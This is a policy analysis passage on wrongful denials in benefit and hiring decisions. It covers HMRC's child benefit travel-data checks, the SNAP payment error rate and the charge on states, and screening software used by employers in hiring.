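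This payroll check can't clear self-employed people, and it takes some judgement. A payment might be a pension from a former employer, for instance, and company directors can stay on a British payroll while living abroad.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and stopped their payments before they could reply. It concluded that 2,245 were ineligible and 1,411 were eligible. So even with the payroll check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped should have kept them.

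HMRC considered the pilot a success. It judged 61% of the claims it investigated ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments. It also treated the 61% as support for stopping payments before questioning claimants.

### What changed in the expansion

In May 2025 a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. HMRC would now stop the benefit of a parent with a job in Britain before looking at the payroll records.

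HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs a different account of the decision in January 2026. He said that the aim was to "streamline" the process and that staff had wrongly judged that dropping the check would make no material difference (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The pilot should have cast doubt on that judgement, because the check had removed one match in eight.

The workshop also approved a much longer form for anyone whose flight had gone to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It had 73 questions on 14 pages, compared with 14 questions on five pages in the pilot. HMRC needed more information about people who might keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the form to all of these travellers, whatever their nationality. It didn't test the form or consult its own customer service specialists.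 HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how many people received it, but believed they were the majority.

The third change, which HMRC had not planned, was a longer search period. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years, instead of the 12 months covered in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some parents got letters about holidays they had taken three years earlier. The longer period also made HMRC more likely to query a claim over an absence that ended before the child was born.

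No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and no committee had to approve changes to it. HMRC told the auditors that staff had "felt empowered" to make the decisions themselves. An internal audit in December 2025 concluded that staff had made these decisions at too low a level, without a formal assessment of the risks.

A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing. In June 2025, HMRC asked the board to let the scheme expand based on the pilot, but didn't mention that the payroll check had been moved at the workshop a month earlier. HMRC considered the check an internal matter outside the board's responsibilities. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout, and it has since introduced an annual check for them.

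The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* quotes the data protection assessment in which HMRC rated the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable" and the severity of the harm as "minimal". Officials expected appeals to deal with any errors and chose not to consult parents. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC helps to fund, said it would have warned officials about Northern Ireland if they had asked.

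A separate equality assessment predicted a small administrative burden for eligible families. HMRC preferred this to making every claimant periodically reconfirm their eligibility, and it had a good argument for that preference, since the scheme contacts fewer than 2% of claimants. But HMRC could also have written to the flagged families and kept paying them while it waited for an answer.

### Autumn 2025

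HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August and early September, then opened them faster. Many parents began to call. One had lost her benefit after missing a flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Another family had turned back at the departure gate when a child had an epileptic seizure.

HMRC discovered the problem in mid-October, according to *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament by the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026). It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

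HMRC then made corrections fairly quickly. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check, which had restored 5,327 people's payments by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. HMRC apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and repaid the money it had withheld. It had settled 76% of the eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, when about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting. HMRC has no figure for the average wait.

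The missing check caused only part of the damage. By April 2026 HMRC had cleared 14,156 people, 5,327 of them (38%) through the payroll check. The simplified check hadn't cleared the other 8,829, so HMRC would probably have stopped most of their payments even if it had looked at the payroll records first. Advance notice could have protected both groups. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That figure appears to leave out the 5,327, whose payments HMRC had also stopped.

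Northern Ireland had the worst results. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found that 744 of the claimants, or 90%, were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few for the problem to show. But if nine in ten of those claimants had been eligible, the pilot would have produced about 126 mistaken matches, and a breakdown by region would probably have revealed the pattern. The payroll check may have hidden part of this pattern by removing people before HMRC opened an enquiry.

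### Comparing the three stages

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with new safeguards. In a letter to the Treasury Committee dated 2 September, Marks (2026) gave early results from this second rollout.

| Stage | Cases counted | Ineligible | When HMRC stopped payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | 4,183 matches | 54% | Immediately |
| First rollout, from August 2025 | 23,794 matches | 38% | Immediately |
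| Second rollout, from March 2026 | About 650 closed cases, out of almost 4,100 opened | Almost half | After a month without a reply |

The percentages for the pilot and the first rollout include people whom the payroll check cleared. The second rollout's figure excludes them because HMRC now removes them before opening an enquiry. Without them, the ineligible share is 61% for the pilot and about 49% for the first rollout. On that basis, the second rollout has so far identified ineligible claimants no better than the first, although Marks compared its result with the lower figure of 39%.

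However, the second rollout's figure will probably rise. People who still live in Britain tend to reply, so HMRC closes their cases first. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December 2025 to 41% two months later.

The drop from 54% to 38% is also hard to interpret. The wider window may have brought in more people who had long since come home. HMRC attributes the drop to the weaker proof it accepted in the first rollout, when a telephone call was enough, and the auditors agreed that this had probably made eligibility easier to confirm. The simplified payroll check also favoured claimants. If some people who had emigrated were confirmed as eligible by telephone, 38% is too low.

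It could also be too high, because HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't reply and counted them as ineligible. In January 2026 Marks told MPs that about 5,600 people had not responded to letters or calls and that HMRC therefore deemed them to have left the country. HMRC had found only about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February, so it probably based most of these findings on people's failure to reply.

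Not answering the letter is evidence that a claimant has emigrated, because someone who has left may well never see it, but it isn't proof. Pearson ignored hers because she thought it was a scam, and called HMRC only when her money didn't arrive. By late July, after some claimants had asked for reconsideration, the ineligible total had fallen to 9,300. HMRC could estimate how many mistakes remain by tracing a random sample of the people who never answered.

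HMRC's published counts have also been inconsistent. Marks told the committee in January that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible by the end of December. In his September letter, he put the figure for the same month at 12,800 and did not explain the difference.

### A return of 14 to 1

HMRC used the pilot's results to estimate that the travel-data scheme, together with some smaller checks, would save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million. That is a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, and the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3. The National Audit Office defines this return as the amount of fraud and error prevented for each pound spent on preventing it. The calculation includes harm to eligible claimants only where it makes extra work for HMRC's staff.

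HMRC expected to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over the five years. It would also have stopped payments to about 47,000 eligible families at the pilot's error rate, or about 118,000 at the first rollout's. Apart from the cost of handling the additional cases, the return would have been the same at either rate.

The savings measure can count a wrongful decision as a gain. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. Most of that is money it would otherwise have paid in later years, because it assumes an undetected claim would have continued for two and a half years. If HMRC ended an eligible parent's claim because the parent never replied, the estimate includes about £6,300 in savings from that mistake.

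Including the harm probably wouldn't have ruled out the scheme, because the wrongful suspensions would have had to do nearly £4,200 of harm to each eligible family to cancel out £60 million. But it could have changed how HMRC ran the scheme. An average family receives about £170 a month at 2026–27 rates, so giving a month's notice would have meant paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants about £1.6 million more, some of which HMRC might have recovered. That is about £110 for each of the 14,400 eligible families. If losing the benefit without warning did more harm than that to the average eligible family, notice was worth giving.

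HMRC paid little compensation for the harm. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63. That is about 23 pence for each of the roughly 14,150 people it had by then found eligible. These families had also received their arrears, so the compensation was only for further losses and distress. A parent who had borrowed money to cover the missing payments would get the interest back only by asking for it and showing the loss.

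HMRC cited the low compensation and the small number of complaints as signs that the effect on claimants had been limited. It also told the auditors that compensation mostly follows complaints, so the total depends on how many people complained as well as how many suffered. Telephone calls almost certainly cost HMRC more than compensation did. It handled over 22,500 calls, which at an illustrative £5 each would have cost about £112,500, or 35 times the compensation.

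### Whether outside pressure supplied the missing cost

The pilot gives a rough idea of how HMRC acted when there was little public attention. HMRC stopped payments to 1,411 eligible claimants in 2024 and still kept its policy of suspending first. In 2025 it did the same to ten times as many people, newspapers and MPs took up their cases, and by November it had promised to give notice. The share of mistakes was also higher in 2025, so publicity wasn't the only difference.

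HMRC says it noticed the problem through claimants' calls and letters from MPs. Calls rose from 8% of active enquiries in late September to 13% in early October. According to The Detail, HMRC's press office had said there was no wider problem, and HMRC changed nothing until the site and the *Guardian* published their reports. The complaints and the press reports came so close together that it is unclear which did more to prompt the change.

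On either account, HMRC had to learn of the mistakes from people outside it. It counted ineligible claims and prevented losses, but it had no measure of how claimants were faring. It tracked complaints only for child benefit investigations as a whole, and those complaints didn't rise. Press reports began with families who had flown from Belfast and come home through Dublin, a pattern that was easy to recognise. Mistakes with a less obvious pattern might have taken longer to reach the press.

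Under pressure, HMRC changed its procedures faster than it changed its opinion of the data. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report that HMRC sent to the Cabinet Office in mid-November 2025. HMRC wrote that the data exchange was working "as expected" and that it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible. It also defended stopping payments first, partly because this prompted people to get in touch. The Treasury Committee was more critical that month, as the headline of Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* indicates.

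HMRC's mistakes also reduced its own savings, which it does measure. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, but the pause in new enquiries helped reduce that to £60 million. Moving the payroll check therefore looks more like carelessness than a calculated decision to let claimants suffer the consequences. The immediate suspensions come closer to operator indifference, because HMRC chose them deliberately, knew from the pilot that they would affect many eligible families, and rated the harm as minimal without asking any parents. Its response once the scale of the problem became clear counts in its favour.

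The National Audit Office credited HMRC with significant savings and with making changes within two to four weeks of problems emerging. It urged the department not to be deterred from trying new methods, and it didn't recommend abandoning the scheme.

### The second rollout

Since March 2026 HMRC has checked payroll records before opening an enquiry. Claimants then have at least a month to reply, and HMRC suspends payments only if they don't. Those whose payments are suspended get another month to send evidence before HMRC decides whether to end the claim. A suspension can still prompt someone like Pearson to call, but people who answer the first letter keep their money while HMRC considers the evidence.

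The matching now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. HMRC leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, and it screens out absences that predate the child's birth. It no longer sends the 73-question form as a first letter, and sends it only to people who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement. Claimants now need two documents instead of four to prove residence, and they can submit them online.

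HMRC began with 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. It raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April. At that pace it would have opened fewer than 2,000 by late July, so it must have sped up considerably to reach the total of almost 4,100. Marks reported in September that HMRC had ended the extra supervision and made the scheme part of its normal operations, with the new safeguards still in place.

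He also expected the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government first forecast. To recover some of the shortfall, HMRC proposed to search a longer period of travel records again, this time with safeguards against querying absences from before a claim began or investigating people twice for the same absence. It planned to revise its savings estimate for the Budget, which the government published on 28 October as HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has opened its own inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and took written evidence until 3 July.

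## Official error rates that leave out wrongful refusals: US food assistance

HMRC measured its overpayments every year but not its wrongful suspensions. American officials measure both kinds of mistake in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, but only one costs the operator much. SNAP helped more than 37 million people buy food in March 2026, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). State agencies decide who qualifies for benefits and how much each household gets, and the federal government pays for them. From October 2027 most states will have to pay a share that depends on an official error rate, which leaves out eligible households the state has refused.

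### Two samples and two error rates

Each month, state reviewers draw one sample of households that receive SNAP and another of households that the state has refused, suspended or cut off. Federal staff then check some of the cases in each sample, and the official rates rest on their findings, as USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, explains. The first sample gives the payment error rate:

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits paid

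The two kinds of error add up and don't cancel out. If a state overpays one household by $100 and underpays another by $100, it has made $200 of errors. Reviewers ignore small errors. The cutoff rose from $57 in fiscal 2025 to $58 in fiscal 2026, according to USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). (The federal fiscal year ends in September.)

The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) describes a review of 1,016 households that had received about $350,000 in benefits. State reviewers found $57,667 of errors, a rate of 16.62%. The state had overpaid 188 eligible households and underpaid 26, and only ten households were ineligible.

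The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, with 9.28% in overpayments and 1.33% in underpayments (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, note that most overpayments go to households that qualify for some help but get too much, and that honest mistakes are far more common than fraud. They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that wants Congress to repeal the new charge on states.

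The second sample gives the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), the share of refusals, suspensions and terminations in which reviewers find a fault. In fiscal 2024 the national rate was 43.81%, and state rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

The CAPER sample contains only people whom a state turned down or cut off, so the rate doesn't measure what share of all eligible people were wrongly refused or cut off. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, misreads a CAPER above 50% as meaning that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. Under the federal rules on eCFR, reviewers must also report procedural problems whether or not the decision was valid.

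In New Mexico, for instance, reviewers found fault with 139 of 811 refusals and closures, or 17.14%. In 31 of those cases the fault was in the notice, such as a letter sent to the wrong address. In others, the decision came too late. Some of these households were probably ineligible all along.

CAPER also misses some wrongful refusals. FRAC gives the example of an applicant who can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview. The state records a failure to complete the interview, and reviewers treat the refusal as proper because they work mainly from the case file, which may not show that the applicant spent two hours on hold. Because CAPER includes some correct refusals and leaves out some wrong ones, it can't be used to work out how many households were wrongly refused.

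### What states will have to pay

Supporters of the new charge reasonably argue that a state lost little by overpaying when the federal government paid for all benefits. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Chairman Boozman Statement on SNAP Error Rate* attributes misspending to this lack of accountability and puts overpayments in fiscal 2025 at more than $8.5 billion. States did have an incentive problem, but it concerned missed cases.

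Congress responded in July 2025 with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which makes states pay a share of benefits according to their payment error rates. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) sets out the bands:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this band in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
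| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | 15%, after a delay | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

In the first year, states can use their rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. On the 2025 rates, 35 states would have to pay. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate the total at roughly $9 billion a year.

A state pays its share on all benefits, so a small increase in the error rate can be very expensive. Michigan's rate of 9.89% would cost it about $300 million a year. A rate 0.11 percentage points higher would cost it about $450 million.

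The delay for states with the highest error rates adds another odd incentive. A state with a rate of at least 13.33% in fiscal 2025 pays nothing until fiscal 2029, and one with a rate that high in fiscal 2026 pays nothing until fiscal 2030. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86%, the largest improvement of any state, and may now owe about $100 million in the first year, when it would have owed nothing at its old rate.

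Groups representing state and local governments asked Congress in January 2026 to postpone the charge for every state. The original schedule was still in place in November, when Newsweek published *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* by its reporter Suzanne Blake.

States pay no comparable charge for a high CAPER. USDA used to pay bonuses to states that performed well, including those with low CAPERs, but Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, according to FRAC. A state whose CAPER is above the national average must still write a plan to correct it.

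Before the 2025 law, penalties for payment errors were much smaller. In 2020, USDA announced nearly $43.5 million in sanctions against 12 states. The new charge is about 200 times as large, so states' responses to the old penalties are a poor guide to what they will do now.

### How refusing eligible people lowers the rate

FRAC points out that a state that refused every applicant would make no payment errors. A state can also improve its rate by refusing only some eligible households, particularly those whose benefits are hard to calculate. In a separate article, FRAC (2026) notes that households with fluctuating earnings have a much higher risk of error than those with fixed incomes, such as pensioners.

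Suppose a state pays 100,000 households $200 a month each, or $20 million in total, and makes $1.7 million of errors. Its rate is 8.5%, so it owes 10% of benefits. Among these households are 5,000 with irregular earnings. All of them are eligible, but each receives $40 a month too much. The state can correct their payments or find a way to refuse them:

| Each month | No change | Correct the 5,000 payments | Refuse the 5,000 households |
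|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | $20 million | $19.8 million | $19 million |
| Payment errors | $1.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Payment error rate | 8.5% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| State's share of benefits | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| State's bill | $2 million | $0.99 million | $0.95 million |

Refusing the 5,000 households saves the state $1.05 million a month, while the households lose $800,000 a month in benefits they were due. The bill for federal taxpayers rises slightly, from $18 million to $18.05 million.

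Correcting the payments saves the state almost as much, about $200 a month for each of the 5,000 households, so the charge is also a strong reason to get payments right. But to correct them, staff must work out each household's changing income, and new staff often take a year or more to become proficient, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum. A demand for extra documents takes effect immediately, and some eligible households will fail to meet it. The law also cut the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25% from October 2026, which leaves states with less money for correcting payments.

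CAPER might not reveal the wrongful refusals. Suppose the state normally refuses or cuts off 10,000 households a month and reviewers would find fault with 2,000 of those decisions, a CAPER of 20%. In the month when the state wrongly refuses 5,000 more, reviewers who recognised every mistake would find 7,000 faults in 15,000 cases, and the rate would rise to 47%. But if the state recorded all the extra refusals as missed interviews, reviewers would find only 2,000 faults in 15,000 cases, and CAPER would fall to 13%.

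The threshold formula applies to any operator. If a missed case costs the operator 20 times as much as a wrongful rejection, rather than five times as much, the threshold for refusing someone falls from 17% to 5%. With the same information about each person, the operator will then miss fewer cases and wrongly reject more people.

Some states seem to keep both error rates low. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* lists eight states with payment error rates below 6% in fiscal 2024. Seven of them had CAPERs between 7% and about 30%, well below the national figure, but Utah's was 67%. Georgia did badly on both measures. These figures suggest that competent administration can reduce both kinds of error, although they predate the new charge, and many of the successful states are small and may have simpler caseloads. The danger is greatest when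 a state has to lower its payment error rate quickly and lacks the staff to do it well.

### More paperwork and fewer recipients

Arizona was in that position. It had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before it began demanding far more documents. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Arizona apparently refused applicants who couldn't prove who lived in their household, even when officials had no reason to doubt them. Some applicants said officials had told them to get a signed statement from someone who could confirm that nobody else lived in their home. Others couldn't get through on the phone for their interview.

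The number of Arizonans receiving SNAP fell by more than half in the ten months after the law passed. The state later stopped requiring proof of household membership except in questionable cases.

Other parts of the 2025 law also reduced participation, including wider work requirements and new limits on immigrants' eligibility. CBPP gives a reason to think that the work requirements were not the main cause of the decline in Arizona. They would be expected to affect adults more than children, but between July and November 2025 the number of children receiving SNAP there fell by 26.3%, slightly more than the 24.5% fall among adults. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the document rules from that of the staff shortage, but either could make eligible families lose their benefits.

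Illinois and Georgia now make most SNAP households recertify, or prove that they are still eligible, twice as often. More frequent checks can reduce overpayments by catching a rise in income sooner, but they also give families more chances to miss a deadline. Bergh and Rosenbaum describe recertification as a leading cause of "churn", in which a household loses SNAP and enrols again within a few months. Many of these households were probably eligible throughout.

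Nationally, the number of people receiving SNAP fell by nearly five million in the year to March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that states would respond to the charge by cutting or ending benefits for about 300,000 people in a typical month. The charge can't account for the whole fall, and nobody has yet established how much of it the charge caused. The charge's effect on payment errors is also unknown, because USDA will not finalise the fiscal 2026 rates until June 2027.

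### AI tools for finding payment errors

The charge has also created a market for software. SAS, which sells a system for finding SNAP errors, quotes one of its consultants saying that such tools have gone from "nice-to-have" to "must-have". He had spent three months visiting dozens of states to discuss their "looming budget crisis".

Rebecca Plevin investigated these purchases for the news site Proof News in November 2026, and Blake reports many of her findings:

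| State | What the system does | Reported results | Rate of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA looks for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case | 17,500 reviews in three months; $150,000 in potential payment errors | Not disclosed |
| Nevada | SAS software, costing about $1 million, scores cases so that staff can check the riskiest first | $130,000 in monthly overpayments, found in the first two months | None reported; the state says the system has caused no wrongful refusals or delays |
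| West Virginia | The same SAS software, costing nearly $900,000 | None yet; full operation expected by early 2027 | None reported |
| Florida | Lawmakers approved $4 million for machine learning to find errors | None reported | None reported |

Michigan's result is small compared with its payment errors. The state pays roughly $3 billion in benefits a year, so at its fiscal 2025 rate it makes about $75 million of payment errors every three months. Even if each error that MiCARA found would have continued for a year, the total would be only $1.8 million. MiCARA is part of a larger effort, and McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, reports that the state's total spending on the problem is $37.5 million. That spending is easy to justify if it avoids a $300 million bill.

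Nevada's result could matter much more, because its rate of 6.22% is just above the 6% cutoff. Its benefits total roughly $1 billion a year, so it needs to cut errors by a little over $180,000 a month to avoid a charge of about $50 million a year. If staff corrected all $130,000 of the overpayments that SAS reported, and all were large enough to count, the state would achieve most of that reduction by using the software.

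States reply to critics that the software doesn't decide who gets benefits. A Michigan spokesperson told Proof News that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." So a wrong flag may lead only to a second look at the file, but it can also cause a delay or a request for another document. Arizona's experience suggests that some eligible families don't get past such requests.

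Caseworkers may also feel pressure to keep the payment error rate low. CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* describes the rate as the main performance measure for local offices and even for individual staff. Reviewers may later find a payment error if a caseworker approves a doubtful claim, but not if the caseworker refuses it.

Accurate payments also benefit families. *Iowa's SNAP error rate below 6%* (Iowa HHS, 2026) says that they give families the correct level of assistance, and credits clearer policies, staff training and better case reviews for the state's progress. Households usually have to repay overpayments, even when the agency made the mistake, so preventing an overpayment can save a family from debt. But a low payment error rate doesn't show that a state handles refusals well. Iowa's rate was 6.14% in fiscal 2024, far below the national average, while its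 CAPER was 45.70%, slightly above the average.

The rate also gives states little reason to correct small underpayments. *Is This Working?*, by Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues, advises states to concentrate on errors above the $58 cutoff, including when they choose cases to train a predictive model. This is sensible for a state trying to lower its bill, but a model trained this way will not learn to detect a $50 monthly underpayment, which costs the household $600 a year.

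The same guide recommends tracking how many reviews find no error. Michigan could easily calculate this figure for MiCARA if its staff recorded the outcome of each flag. This would be a useful start, but a flag would look correct if staff wrongfully refused benefits after it, as with the DWP's advances model.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that the system works, particularly for complicated applications and applicants whose first language isn't English. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes the group's concern about using AI where there are "incentives to deny the benefits in error". Michigan has reason to take the request seriously because its earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

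### Charging for both kinds of error

Congress could remove much of the incentive to refuse eligible people by counting the benefits a state wrongly withholds as payment errors. In the worked example, refusing the 5,000 households would then give the state $2.3 million in errors, or 12% of the benefits it paid. It would owe 15% of those benefits, or $2.85 million a month, $850,000 more than if it had done nothing. Correcting the payments would still save it $1.01 million.

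The current CAPER would be a bad basis for such a charge. A state would pay as much for sending an unclear letter to an ineligible household as for refusing an eligible one, and it could reduce its bill by recording more refusals as missed interviews. A better measure would require reviewers to contact a random sample of refused households, including those who missed an interview or didn't send a document, and work out what each should have received. That would cost more than reading case files, and reviewers would be unable to trace some households.

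Higher charges could also lead states to leave SNAP. Alabama has said publicly that the existing charge might make it leave, according to Brookings, and every eligible household in the state would then lose its benefits. Bonuses for low rates of wrongful refusal would avoid that risk, but they would have to be large to compete with the savings from reducing payment errors. Michigan would save about $150 million a year by getting its payment error rate below 8%.

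If states paid a fixed share of each dollar of error, instead of a rate that jumps between bands, a state just above a cutoff would no longer save millions by removing a few thousand difficult cases. But refusing an overpaid household would still reduce the state's charge as much as correcting its payment, unless the calculation included the benefits withheld.

States can measure the harm without waiting for Congress. Zielinskie and colleagues recommend tracking CAPER, participation and refusals over missing paperwork alongside the payment error rate. They also suggest testing changes on a random half of cases, such as those with even case numbers. A state that tested a new document requirement this way could learn within weeks how many more households it was turning away. It would then need to contact some of those households to find out how many had been eligible.

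## Hiring: qualified applicants rejected without anyone finding out

Employers usually have no reason to check whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. They also have no written rules to check against, unlike state officials, who can recheck the income of a household refused SNAP. Applicants can't tell whether their rejection was a mistake, because the email looks the same whether the employer had better candidates or the software misread their CV.

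### Why the employer loses so little

Suppose 500 people apply for one job, and 50 of them are qualified. A filter discards half of the qualified applicants and 90% of the others. The employer now has 70 applications to read instead of 500, and still has 25 qualified candidates for the one job.

The filter may have discarded the best applicant. If it discards qualified people at random, the best of the remaining 25 will rank about second among the original 50, on average. So even an employer that can spot the best person in an interview loses only the difference between its first and second choices. Because the employer's own loss is so small, the threshold formula supports rejecting people on slight evidence.

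This one filter also does limited harm to applicants. Only one person could have got the job, so on average each of the 25 lost a one-in-fifty chance. The harm becomes serious when the same people lose that chance at one employer after another.

An employer with few qualified applicants has more to lose. If only three qualified people apply and the filter has an even chance of discarding each, it will discard all three one time in eight. Large employers often have too many applicants instead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games. Each position in the data drew 2,404 applications on average, and the software recommended against about 1,000 of them.

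Harvard Business School's *Hidden Workers* (2021) surveyed employers in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that 94% used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates (cited in Li, Raymond and Bergman, *Hiring as Exploration*, 2025). Many of these tools only matched CVs against listed requirements. In a 2020 survey of human resources executives, 39% said they used predictive analytics in hiring, up from 10% in 2016.

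Employers can also lose good applicants without rejecting them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 68% of those who had to attend a live online interview and 40% of those who had to record answers for later assessment. The shares were similar among applicants with CV scores in the top quarter, at 89%, 70% and 40%.

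More than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the same interview platform. These companies may have accepted losing some qualified applicants in exchange for cheaper interviews, or they may not have known they were losing them, since an employer needs a comparison group to measure the loss.

### Outcomes that employers never see

A filter's mistakes are hard to correct because employers see only how the people they hire perform. Suppose a filter rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. The employer hires 100 people without such gaps, and 80 do well. These results don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done well.

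A manager will notice if a bad candidate gets through and may ask for a stricter filter, but the employer sees nothing unusual when the filter rejects a good candidate. Retraining the system on the new hires can therefore reduce the number of bad candidates who get through while leaving wrongful rejections unchanged. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the people the employer selected.

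The pymetrics models had a version of this problem in their training data. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of good candidates. For contrast, it used random profiles from its database. Some of those people might have been excellent at the job, but nothing in the training data identified them.

To learn about rejected applicants, Li and colleagues studied a large American company that hired consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. It assigned CVs at random to screeners, some stricter than others. If the strict screeners were rejecting only weaker applicants, the people they passed should have done better in the later stages than those passed by lenient screeners. They did no better, so the strict screeners were apparently rejecting people about as likely to succeed as those they accepted.

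This comparison was possible only because the screeners disagreed. When software applies a fixed threshold, no borderline applicant gets through because of a lenient screener. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, similarly argues from a formal model that an algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove the humans' biases only if those decisions were inconsistent enough to let some of the disfavoured applicants through. Otherwise, the algorithm will repeat the biases or make them worse.

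### The same mistake at many employers

A rival may hire the good applicant whom one employer overlooks, but that is less likely if it uses the same software.

Suppose each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified person. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject that person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share one system that always gives the same answer, the probability is one in five.

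If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, a qualified person who applies to all ten gets two wrongful rejections on average, whether the employers use independent screening systems or share one. With independent systems, nearly everyone still gets several chances. A shared system wrongly rejects one person in five from all ten jobs and the other four from none. Each employer's error rate is 20% either way, so employers can't tell the difference from their own records.

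Sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too, as the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). If two firms hire from the same pool with the same ranking, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on a list with the same mistakes, whereas its own assessment might have picked out someone the shared ranking undervalued. In their model, firms can make worse hires overall with a shared algorithm even if it is more accurate than either firm's own method.

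In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer is not usually a serious wrong, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. It becomes serious when the same arbitrary rule excludes a person from a large share of the available opportunities. The argument applies even to a system that treats every racial group alike and is more accurate than a human recruiter. It doesn't apply to someone who can't do the work, because all of that person's rejections may be correct.

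Creel also co-wrote the pymetrics study, which measured how often this happens across about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended against 10% for all four. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended against 4% for all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

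Applicants couldn't easily get a fresh assessment. pymetrics reused their game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But the researchers estimated that an applicant would have to try 25 positions to be 99.9% sure of passing at least one, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

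These figures don't distinguish wrongful rejections from justified ones, because the data contain no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job. Careful employers with separate systems would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 large American firms, and found that those firms' rejections looked independent. But the earlier experimenters had made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repetition at pymetrics came from employers sharing a vendor.

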